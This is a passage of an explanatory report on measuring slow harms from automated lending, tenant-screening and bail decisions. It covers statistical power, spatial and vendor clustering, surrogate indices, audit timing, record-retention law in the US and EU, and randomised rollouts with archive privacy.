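The CBS study of the Dutch childcare benefits affair had a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so its minimum detectable effect was about 1.7 points. The affair would have had to raise the share of families with a child protection measure from about 4.0 to 5.7 percent for CBS to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

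Slow harms are often small. Suppose about half of all adults own a home and a tenant score lowers that share by half a percentage point. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, so n = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.005)² ≈ 157,000 people per group.

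Suppose half the landlords who bought the software never used it, so that only half the people recorded as scored really were. The average difference between the groups then falls by half, to a quarter of a point. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, to about 627,000 per group.

Failed links add to this. The table starts with the half-point harm and adds one problem at a time. It assumes that missed and false matches are random, and that a false match adds a stranger whom the score did not affect.

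| Problem | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 157,000 |
| Researchers can trace only 55 percent of people | 285,000 |
| 10 percent of the matches are also false | 352,000 |
| Only half the people were also really scored | 1,408,000 |

Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues found 55 percent of children from HOLC cities in 1970s tax returns. Losing 10 percent of the matches raises the number of people a study needs by 11 percent, but getting 10 percent of them wrong raises it by 23 percent. A strict matching rule is therefore usually better for detecting a very small effect, even though it loses people, provided that it loses them evenly from both groups.

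A study that is too small can also overestimate the effects it detects. If the true effect is one standard error, any statistically significant estimate is about twice the true size or more.

### Three vendors, three pieces of evidence

These calculations treat each person as a separate piece of evidence. Automated decisions often violate that assumption because one program makes so many of them. If a screening company's program attaches eviction cases to the wrong people, or the company sells mostly in cities with rising rents, the same error affects the data on everyone the program scored. Adding another million of the company's applicants doesn't reduce that error. Statisticians call a group with a shared error a cluster.

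If three vendors serve a whole market, the researcher may have only three independent units. Suppose each vendor scored a million people, and home ownership in the three groups later fell by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points relative to similar people without a score. The average loss is 2 points. Treating the three million people as independent would give a standard error of about 0.04 points, which would overstate how certain the harm is.

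With the three vendors as the units, the standard error depends on how much their results differ. The standard deviation of 1, 2 and 3 is 1, so the standard error is 1/√3 = 0.58, and the estimate is 3.5 standard errors from zero. That would normally be convincing, but a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is unreliable, so the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 4.3. The p-value is 0.07, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level, even though the data include three million people and all three vendors' customers lost ground.

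Detecting an effect is harder still when only one vendor changes its software, because researchers can't tell how much that vendor's results would have changed anyway. In *Response to MacKinnon and Webb*, Burden, Canon and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this kind of problem in studies of public policies, where researchers can underestimate uncertainty if a policy covers very few clusters or nearly all of them.

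Comparing people just above and just below a score cutoff largely avoids the problem. The same program scored both groups, so any error it made about all of them cancels out, and each person near the cutoff counts as nearly separate evidence. With a million decisions, researchers can therefore measure precisely how a refusal affects people near the cutoff.

### Neighbouring places repeat each other

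Redlining researchers face a similar problem because neighbouring streets resemble each other. Spatial noise is variation that is unrelated to the cause under study but similar in nearby places. Two maps of such noise can easily seem related, because a patch of high values on one will often happen to lie over a patch of high or low values on the other.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate this with 250 imaginary towns. They generated two unrelated noise maps, one as a "historical variable" and the other as a "modern outcome", and ran an ordinary regression. Its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, should exceed 2 in about 5 percent of such trials. It exceeded 2 in 38 percent and 4 in 8 percent. With noise this strongly correlated, an average over the 250 towns is about as precise as an average over 12 independent ones.

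Research on historical persistence links a place's present condition to something that happened there long ago. Well-known examples connect the slave trade to mistrust in Africa today and colonial labour boundaries to poverty in Peru. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly replaced the historical variable with spatial noise in 27 such studies and found that the regression often fitted better. In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for regional trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

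The 2024 paper covers 30 studies. For the 24 whose historical variable was not a simple yes or no, Conley and Kelly estimated how strongly neighbouring places resembled each other on that variable. They generated many fake versions of the variable with the same spatial pattern and reran the original regression on each. If the method is sound, about 5 percent of the fakes should come out significant, but in the median study 27 percent did.

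Their remedy is to add to the regression a flexible surface that absorbs broad regional trends, and to calculate standard errors from a few very large clusters, usually four, instead of many small ones. With four clusters, a result needs a t-statistic of 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Only two of the 30 studies remained significant at that level.

The other 28 effects may still exist. With four clusters, only a very large effect can pass, and Conley and Kelly write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They also reran only one leading regression from each study, so other evidence in the same study may be sounder.

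Voth (2020) had answered the earlier critiques in *Persistence*, agreeing that researchers sometimes try many specifications until one works, or credit the wrong cause, but concluding that persistence is real. Voth finds the evidence most convincing when researchers measure the same thing at both dates or can follow people who moved away. For example, Africans whose ancestral areas suffered heavily from the slave trade are less trusting even after they migrate, so poverty in their old surroundings can't be the whole explanation. Voth co-wrote two of the 30 studies. The one on the Spanish Inquisition is among the two that survived, and the one on medieval pogroms and Nazi votes ended with a p-value of 0.07.

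The two sides have since moved closer on method. In *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference* (2021), the econometricians Müller and Watson argued that researchers lacked practical, reliable methods for the range of spatial data they use. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (2026), Becker, Boll and Voth provide software for Müller and Watson's later tests, which look for variables that drift so persistently across a map that unrelated ones appear connected.

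### Does this undermine the redlining results?

Two of the 30 studies, none of which is about the HOLC maps, compare places on either side of an old dividing line. The study of colonial labour in Peru reported a p-value of 0.001, and the study of rents near a London pump that had spread cholera reported one below 0.001. Conley and Kelly's method gives 0.19 and 0.52 respectively. The method may be too severe for such studies, because the surface it uses to remove regional trends can also absorb part of a real difference at a line.

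Redlining researchers, unlike most others in this literature, can subtract the gap that existed before the maps. According to *Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2019), ignoring the resemblance between neighbours does little damage when the before and after periods are close together, or when the two groups are alike. A study of slow harm needs decades between its two periods, so the protection that comes from close periods weakens as the harm has more time to grow.

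A study without earlier data is in a much worse position. Huang (2026) proves in *The Spatial Confounding Endgame* that with data on a regular grid of fixed resolution, an unmeasured cause can be mistaken for an effect of any size and either sign, unless the researcher already knows how the remaining variation behaves. More elaborate regressions on the same data can't solve this, so researchers need stronger assumptions or further information, such as data from other years or a rule that assigned the treatment.

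Census tracts are not a regular grid, but like grid cells they hide whatever happens inside them. Overlaying the 1930s maps on the latest census would therefore be weak evidence even about whether the maps did harm or good. The population cutoff and the censuses taken before the maps supply the kind of further information that Huang describes.

### Fake lines, fake cutoffs and too many tests

Researchers can check whether a result could be noise by running the same analysis on placebos, or fake treatments. For a boundary study, they could draw 999 fake lines and measure the gap across each. If 30 of these gaps are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 31/1,000, or about 3 percent. The fake lines have to run through places similar to those around the real line. If most of them cross uniform suburbs, almost any real line will look exceptional.

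Mello and Cho's lines between areas of the same grade were placebos of this kind, while Aaronson and colleagues used weighted grid lines as a comparison group.

Placebo cutoffs work the same way, but researchers often try too few. Hynsjö and Perdoni tested seven false population cutoffs. If the real cutoff gives the largest difference of the eight, that could happen by chance one time in eight, or 12.5 percent. Getting that down to 5 percent takes at least 19 placebos, and more if they share many of the same cities.

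Automated decisions allow many placebo tests. Later home ownership should not jump at a score where no lender changes its decision. Outcomes from before the application, such as whether the applicant owned a home five years earlier, should not jump at the real cutoff.

Testing many outcomes and groups can also make a real harm harder to detect. Suppose an auditor examines four outcomes for five groups of applicants. If the software has no effect and the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction, which Aaronson and colleagues applied to their four outcomes, would require a p-value below 0.0025 in each test. That would raise the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 3.9 standard errors, so detecting the half-point harm would require about 300,000 people per group instead of 157,000. An auditor can avoid most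 of this increase by naming one main outcome in advance.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

If software refuses someone a flat in 2026, researchers must wait 25 years to see that person's tax record for 2051. They can try to estimate the long-term effect sooner from surrogates, which are early outcomes that predict a later one. Doctors do this when they use tumour size to predict survival.

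Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction. Their method needs two datasets. One records who received the treatment and what happened to them early on. The other covers people whose early and late outcomes are both known, but it doesn't need to record who was treated. With S for early outcomes, X for background characteristics and Y for the late outcome, the calculation is:

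index(S, X) = average Y among people in the second dataset with the same S and X

effect on Y = average index of treated people − average index of untreated people

Both averages in the second line come from the first dataset, after adjusting for background differences between the groups. If the relationships are linear, the predicted late effect is the sum of the effects on the early outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's weight in predicting the late one. Suppose that two years after a refusal, applicants' credit scores are 20 points lower and their incomes $500 lower than they would have been. In the older data, each additional ten points of credit score goes with a home ownership rate one percentage point higher 25 years later, and so does each additional $1,000 of income. The predicted effect on ownership is −2.0 − 0.5 = −2.5 percentage points.

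Estimating a late effect from early outcomes this way requires three assumptions. The first is that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded background characteristics. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know the early outcomes, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict the late one. The third, comparability, is that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both datasets.

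Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job-training programme for Californian welfare recipients in the 1980s. A lottery had assigned people to the programme, and researchers had followed them for 36 quarters, so its long-term effect was known. In Riverside County, the programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and tried to estimate that figure from its early ones, using data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early and late outcomes were related.

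| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After one quarter, the index was only about a sixth of the true effect. After six quarters, it was close to the true effect of 6.4, while assuming that the early effect would last gave almost double that figure.

The three other places failed the comparability test. People in Riverside ended up with employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background. This difference cancels out if it is the same for treated and untreated people, which may be why the estimate was still good. Without assuming surrogacy, Athey and colleagues could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so nearly all of the method's precision comes from the assumptions.

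### Harms that the early outcomes miss

In the invented example, suppose the refusal also forces the family to move far from the applicant's work, which eventually lowers home ownership by another 3 points but doesn't affect credit or income in the first two years. The true effect is then −5.5 points, but the index still gives −2.5, and more data would only narrow the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

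In the redlining research, schooling would have been an obvious early outcome to track for children on the graded streets, but their lost schooling probably explains only about three-fifths of their lost wages. An index based on schooling alone would have missed the rest.

Early outcomes can even be the opposite of later ones. In Musto's study of deleted bankruptcies, the early rise in credit scores later reversed, so an index built on the first year's scores would probably have predicted a lasting benefit.

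A change in the law causes a different error, because the index works only if early outcomes keep predicting late ones as they used to. To predict outcomes 25 years ahead, researchers have to estimate the weights from people whose 25 years have already passed, so the weights describe an older market. If a new law halved the link between credit scores and home ownership, the predicted loss in the example would be 1.5 points instead of 2.5. An economist in 1950 who used earlier generations to predict the maps' effect in 2010 could not have accounted for the lending laws of the 1960s and 1970s.

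Of the two errors, the missed channel is probably more dangerous for slow harms. Athey and colleagues' bias formulas imply that when the treatment has barely altered the early outcomes, a changed link between early and late outcomes adds little error, while a missed channel adds almost its full effect. A harm that is small at first and large later fits this case.

Newer methods relax the assumptions. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers specify how strongly the treatment and the late outcome remain related among people with the same early outcomes and background. If that is unknown, the method gives a range of possible effects instead of one number. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden causes that affect both early and late outcomes. Family wealth, for example, could raise both a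 person's credit score and their chance of owning a home, which would exaggerate the weight on the score. The paper uses other variables as stand-ins for the hidden cause and applies this method to Job Corps, an American training programme for young people. The method needs good stand-ins, which a lender's files may not contain.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched known long-term effects. For job training, the library might include an index based on six quarters of employment data. It can't yet include one for lending or tenant screening, because no one has followed people for decades after an automated refusal.

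### When a first audit would be too early

Suppose an auditor compares the share of people with a good credit record in two groups, using 5,000 people from each, and the share is about half. The standard error is one percentage point, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points. In the invented example used for the compounding formula, the gap is 1.0 point after one year and reaches 10 in the long run. An audit after one year would detect the gap about one time in six. The gap doesn't pass 2.8 points until the fourth year.

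| Year of audit | Gap (points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 39,200 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 900 |

Harms can also take years to grow, as the damage to evicted tenants' credit did. Some outcomes rarely occur early. Few 22-year-olds own a home, whether or not their applications were refused, so a study that measures young applicants' home ownership after two years will find almost no difference, however many people it includes.

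Waiting can also make an effect harder to detect, because links between records fail, comparison groups adopt the same software, and the effect may fade. The redlining gap in the Black share of residents peaked around 1970 but was small in both 1940 and 2010, so an auditor who looked at only one of those two years could have dismissed it.

The right date for the first audit therefore depends on the size of the study and on how fast the harm could plausibly grow, and an auditor can calculate both before starting. If the 5,000-person audit is done in the first year and finds a gap of zero, its 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to +2 points. Even a 2-point gap would be only a fifth of the one this example eventually reaches. An agency that reads the result as "no harm" may stop keeping the records before the fourth year, when an audit of the same size would probably have found the harm.

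## What to record and build in now

An audit can use only the records that somebody kept. Suppose that Denise Reed applies for a mortgage in Toledo, Ohio. The lender's software gives her a score of 617 and recommends refusal because the lender's minimum is 620. A loan officer agrees, and the lender turns her down on 9 March 2027. For researchers to find out in 2055 how the refusal affected her, the record of this decision would need eleven entries, which would fit on one page.

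| Field | Entry for Reed | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linkable pseudonym | A code made from her Social Security number | Find her later income, addresses and home ownership |
| Date | 9 March 2027 | Compare applicants before and after a change in the software or the law |
| Place | Census block of the house | Look for neighbourhoods where refusals cluster |
| Inputs as seen | Income, debts and everything else the software received | Compare her with similar applicants and trace errors in the data |
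| Model version | 4.2 | Separate the effects of different versions |
| Score | 617 | Compare her with people just above the cutoff |
| Threshold | 620 | Find the cutoff without guessing |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Measure how often staff followed the software |
| Human override | None | Separate the officer's influence from the software's |
| Final decision | Refused | Estimate the effect of the refusal itself |
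| System's start and end dates | In use since 1 February 2027 | Compare lenders that started or stopped at different times |

The record should include the software's recommendation as well as the score and cutoff, because many systems also apply fixed rules, such as refusing anyone with a recent foreclosure. The software can therefore turn down a person who scored 700 when the cutoff is 620. The override entry should also show whether the officer saw the score before forming an opinion, because an officer who agreed with the software may have had no opinion of their own.

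The pseudonym needs the most care. A lender could run Reed's Social Security number through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of characters. But there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone with the file could hash them all and look for her code. The function therefore has to include a secret key:

code = hash(secret key, Social Security number)

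A statistical agency could hold the key and produce the codes for every lender and landlord. Reed's refusal in 2027 and a rejected rental application in 2028 would then have the same code, and researchers would never see her number. The agency could end the project simply by destroying the key, because no one could then match the codes to new files.

The record can leave out Reed's race because the agency that links the files can often add it from the census. The Federal Reserve did something similar in 2007, when it matched credit files to Social Security records.

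In tenant screening, a shared case number would link the screening company's score to the landlord's decision, but only if landlords had to report their decisions.

### Keeping the software too

Researchers with a working copy of version 4.2 could score Reed's application again. They could remove a medical debt to see whether she would have passed, or score the application with a later version.

Rescoring can also reveal harm that averages hide. Suppose the lender replaces version 4.2 with 5.0 on 1 July 2029, and each refuses 30 percent of applicants. Of every 100 applicants, the old version alone would refuse 4, and the new version alone would refuse another 4. If a refusal lowers later home ownership by 10 percentage points, the losses among the newly refused cancel the gains among the newly approved, and average ownership stays the same.

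Researchers who score every applicant with both versions can tell the two groups apart. Suppose ownership also rises by 2 points for everyone for some other reason.

| Applicants | Change in later ownership after the switch |
|---|---|
| Refused only by the new version | −10 + 2 = −8 |
| Refused only by the old version | +10 + 2 = +12 |

The difference is −8 − 12 = −20 points. The switch changed the two groups' treatment in opposite directions, so the effect of a refusal is half of that, or −10 points. This assumes that a refusal does the same damage in both groups and that the lender always follows the software.

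To run the model again decades later, an archive needs its parameters, the code that prepares the inputs, the settings and the other programs the model depends on. A good deposit would also include a thousand test applications with their original scores, so that archivists could rerun them every year and notice when the copy stops working. After only a few years, Pymetrics could no longer rescore every applicant.

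A lender that uses a large language model over the internet has no copy of the model to deposit, and the developer may retire it. The lender can still save the exact instructions, the model's name and version, and the full reply. Researchers could read how the model had assessed Reed, but they could not test what would have changed its answer unless the developer kept the retired version running.

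### What lenders have to keep

CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires Reed's lender to keep her application, any other recorded information it used to evaluate her, and its notice and reasons for refusal for 25 months. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the lender may delete all these records from 9 April 2029, almost three years before that deadline.

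For most business loans, the record retention period is 12 months. If the business had more than $1 million in revenue, it is only 60 days, unless the business asks in writing for the lender's reasons or for longer retention.

The official *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender that makes credit decisions mechanically to comply by keeping only the information it entered into the computer. Read literally, that covers Reed's inputs but not her score, the threshold or the model version. Her inputs and a working copy of the model would reproduce the score, but the rule doesn't require the lender to keep a copy. The confidential federal mortgage file would hold her score and the software's recommendation, but not her pseudonym or the model version. The CFPB's July 2026 changes to its credit rules did not remove the record-retention section, which still appears in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer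 Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with several uses in policing and the courts. Its list doesn't mention private tenant screening. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. But the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it doesn't explicitly require a credit model's log to contain the score or the threshold.

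Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, requires something different (European Commission's *Article 26*). Banks keep them under financial services rules instead. The system's supplier must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system's launch (Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*). If a lender were still using a model in 2040 that launched in 2028, the supplier could already have discarded the documentation.

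None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit and criminal justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 may never have to meet the new requirements unless it significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

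The amendments also let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, and may not pass it to anyone else. A researcher in 2050 would therefore have to rely on a statistical agency's records, like the records of parents' origins that CBS used.

European data protection law generally bars organisations from keeping identifiable data for longer than their purpose requires. It makes an exception, with safeguards, for research and for archives in the public interest. This exception would allow an archive of automated decisions, but the law does not require anyone to build one.

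### Colorado and the federal archives

Colorado's new law comes closer to Reed's eleven entries. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about loans and about buying or renting a home, among other things, but not bail or sentencing. For at least three years after a decision, lenders and landlords must keep the records needed to show that they complied, which "may include" the software version and a log of changes. Developers must keep both for three years after creating the records.

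The Colorado law also lets refused applicants ask for the software's name, version and developer. Reed, who applied in Ohio, has no such right. A Colorado applicant who filed the reply with other papers might still have it after the lender deleted its copy.

Colorado's law should take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the same date as the deadline for the detailed rules. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first,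 and asks for at least a year's delay. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) warns that many systems may fall outside them.

Federal agencies, by contrast, may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, which keeps about 1 to 3 percent of federal records permanently. The FHA, which destroyed its records of where it insured loans, now has its own scoring software, TOTAL. A schedule could require the FHA to keep TOTAL's scores permanently, but it would have to name them, because the agency will probably destroy any scores filed with ordinary loan paperwork when it destroys the paperwork.

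The table sets the legal periods against the time that researchers needed to see some of the effects described earlier.

| Time after the decision | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Most users of high-risk AI in the EU may delete their logs |
| 25 months | American lenders may delete a consumer's application |
| 3 years | Colorado landlords may delete their compliance records |
| 5 to 6 years | The damage to evicted tenants' finances is still growing |
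| 10 years from launch | EU suppliers may discard a system's documentation |
| About 20 years | Young people who lost disability benefits have faced 20 percent more criminal charges |
| About 35 years | Children from lower-graded streets earn less, and the racial gap at the HOLC lines is near its peak |

For Reed's record to be useful, someone would have to keep it for about 40 years. Storage is cheap, since ten million records at 10 kilobytes each would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Most of the cost would be staff to check deposits, control access and move old files to new formats.

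### Leaving someone to compare with

Even perfect records can't show what effect a system had if everybody went through it. Organisations can avoid this problem when they introduce the system, for much less than it would cost researchers to solve it later.

A staggered start is the easiest method. Suppose a state wants to use a new risk score in 40 courts. It can add eight courts a year, chosen by lottery, so that in the fourth year 32 courts use the score and eight don't. Researchers lose that comparison in the fifth year, when all 40 courts use the score, but they can still follow people from the first four years for the rest of their lives. Many agencies already introduce software gradually because they can't train all their staff at once. They only need to choose the order by lottery instead of starting with the most eager courts.

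A lender can also decide some applications near its threshold at random. Suppose 5,000 applicants score between 600 and 619, just below the threshold, and the lender approves a random tenth of them. Researchers could then compare 500 approved applicants with 4,500 refused ones. If about half of all these applicants later own a home, the minimum detectable effect is 6.6 percentage points. If researchers can trace only 55 percent of the applicants, it rises to 8.9 points. They could still detect a loss of 10 points, the size in the earlier invented mortgage example.

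The lottery also helps with selective labels, because the lender sees who repays among people it would otherwise have refused. In this case the record needs a twelfth entry, the probability of approval, so that researchers can weight each applicant correctly.

The third method is to hold back a small group whom the software never scores. Detecting a half-point drop in home ownership would take a group of about 80,000 people, or 2 percent of 4 million applicants. They have to stay in the group every time they apply, as in the Utah bail trial. The agency that issues the pseudonyms could choose the group by the last digits of each code, so that every lender and landlord would hold back the same people.

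A held-back group isn't enough to measure the software's full effect on a market, because held-back applicants compete for flats with scored ones and may do better or worse as a result. If the agency held back 2 percent of applicants in some cities and 30 percent in others, researchers could estimate how much scored applicants' results depend on the share of applicants who are unscored.

### Is it fair to decide by lottery?

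A lender that decides some loans by lottery should tell applicants that chance plays a part. It can avoid the worst unfairness by using the lottery only to approve people it would otherwise have refused, so that nobody loses a loan because of the draw. Families may still object that their chance of a home shouldn't depend on a lottery they never agreed to join, but they didn't agree to the software either, and a cutoff that separates a credit score of 619 from 620 is already close to arbitrary. Using a new model on every applicant at once is also an experiment, and its results are hard to learn from.

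That reply is weaker for other decisions. A flat can go to only one household, so a lucky applicant displaces somebody else. An extra loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay it, so the lottery should include only applicants who score well above the level at which most borrowers default. No court should draw lots to decide who goes to jail, and Dane County's lottery decided only whether the commissioner received a score.

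Experiments are harder to justify when harms are slow. Doctors can stop a drug trial when patients in one group start to get worse, but the damage from automated decisions might not show for twenty years, when nobody can undo it. Without a trial, the same damage would reach everyone and might never be detected. I think this justifies staggered starts and one-way lotteries. A permanent held-back group is harder to defend because evidence builds up over time, and at some point the organisation will have good reason to think that one group is worse off. It should decide in advance when to review the results and which early results would end the experiment.

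### When the owner loses interest

Organisations often drop a system after people complain that it is harmful. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems. In Arkansas, a program cut the hours of home care for many disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Nobody in the state could explain to one of these people why their hours had been cut. The state abandoned the program three years later, after a court invalidated it.

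Some of those people may still have worse health or lower family income because of the lost care, and researchers could find out if they knew how many hours of care each person lost under the program. But a state has little reason to pay to store the decisions of a program it has just failed to defend in court.

The date an agency stops using a system is also useful to researchers. Dozens of American police departments used the forecasting software PredPol, and Johnson and colleagues note that some abandoned it while others did not. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after some departments stopped, if those departments recorded the date.

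When a vendor goes bankrupt, whoever winds it up may sell its records or delete them to save money. The EU's AI Act leaves each member state to decide how a bankrupt supplier's documentation stays available, but this rule doesn't cover decision logs. Requiring vendors to deposit copies of their records with a public archive every few months, while they are still in business, and to pay for storage in advance would be safer.

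The legal duty to keep records for a lawsuit begins only when someone has reason to expect one. Reed's lender must keep her file beyond 25 months if it knows that it is under investigation or has received notice of a suit, but only until the case ends. American courts also expect companies to preserve evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. With a slow harm, no one can see a lawsuit coming when the decision is made. In April 2029, neither Reed nor the lender has any reason to think that the refusal will matter in 2055.

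The amended AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to retain data. The office's authority mainly covers systems built by the developers of general-purpose models and systems on very large online platforms. It excludes most systems supplied by banks and police forces.

Longer retention rules may also encourage companies to record less, because every record is possible evidence against them. A lender could have its staff type in the final decision and claim that the software only summarised the file. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by barring plaintiffs from using the archive in court, as federal law does for individual census returns. The credit rules already offer a small protection of this kind by making the results of certain voluntary self-tests privileged if the lender corrects the problems it finds.

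But a complete ban would keep Reed from using the best evidence of what had happened to her. A fairer compromise might keep individual records out of court but let researchers publish findings that name the lender. She could then learn that the software had harmed people like her, and sue using her own papers. Companies would probably still resist, since a published finding could cost them more than any single lawsuit.

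### Privacy and the risk of a permanent file

An archive that connects people's loan refusals, evictions and bail decisions over 40 years would be dangerous even if researchers used it well. Hackers could steal it, and a later legislature could unseal it and let the government use it to find people. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

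The archive can limit the damage by holding fewer records. Researchers who study a cutoff mostly need records of people close to it. Suppose a lender has a million applicants, of whom 80,000 scored within 20 points of the cutoff. Keeping all 80,000 and a random 5 percent of the others would leave 126,000 records, about 13 percent of the total. The agency should choose the 5 percent by pseudonym, as with the held-back group, so that for each person the archive holds either every decision or only those near a cutoff.

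Different organisations could also hold the decisions, the later outcomes and the secret key, so that a thief would need to break into more than one. Researchers would work in a secure centre, where they could link the files but take out only results that staff had checked. Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues followed children from the graded streets under this kind of arrangement at the Census Bureau, and CBS has a similar one for Dutch registers.

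Approval to use a secure centre can take a long time, and the agency that runs the centre can turn down a question it finds awkward or impractical, as CBS did with the Dutch commission on child removals. An independent panel should decide which projects go ahead, and the archive should publish the rejected proposals.

Public data are also becoming less exact to protect privacy. Census Bureau tests showed that outsiders could reconstruct many individual records from the tables it published for 2010, so for 2020 it added random noise to most block-level figures, including population and race. State population totals and the number of housing units in each block stayed exact.

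Random noise matters little in an average over many places. Suppose the error in a block's count of Black residents typically has a standard deviation of 4 people, and the strip on each side of a HOLC line has nine blocks of 100 people each. The error for each strip is then √9 × 4 = 12 people in 900, or 1.3 percentage points. The error in the gap between the two sides is 1.9 points, which is too large to learn much about a single street. Over 1,000 boundaries, the error in the average gap falls to about 0.06 points.

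The adjustments the bureau made after adding the noise are more of a problem. It corrected negative counts and made the tables consistent with one another. This tends to raise very small counts and lower large ones, so neighbouring blocks can look more alike than they are. If the racial gap at the old lines is smaller in 2020 than in 2010, a researcher with only the public tables can't be sure how much of the change is real.
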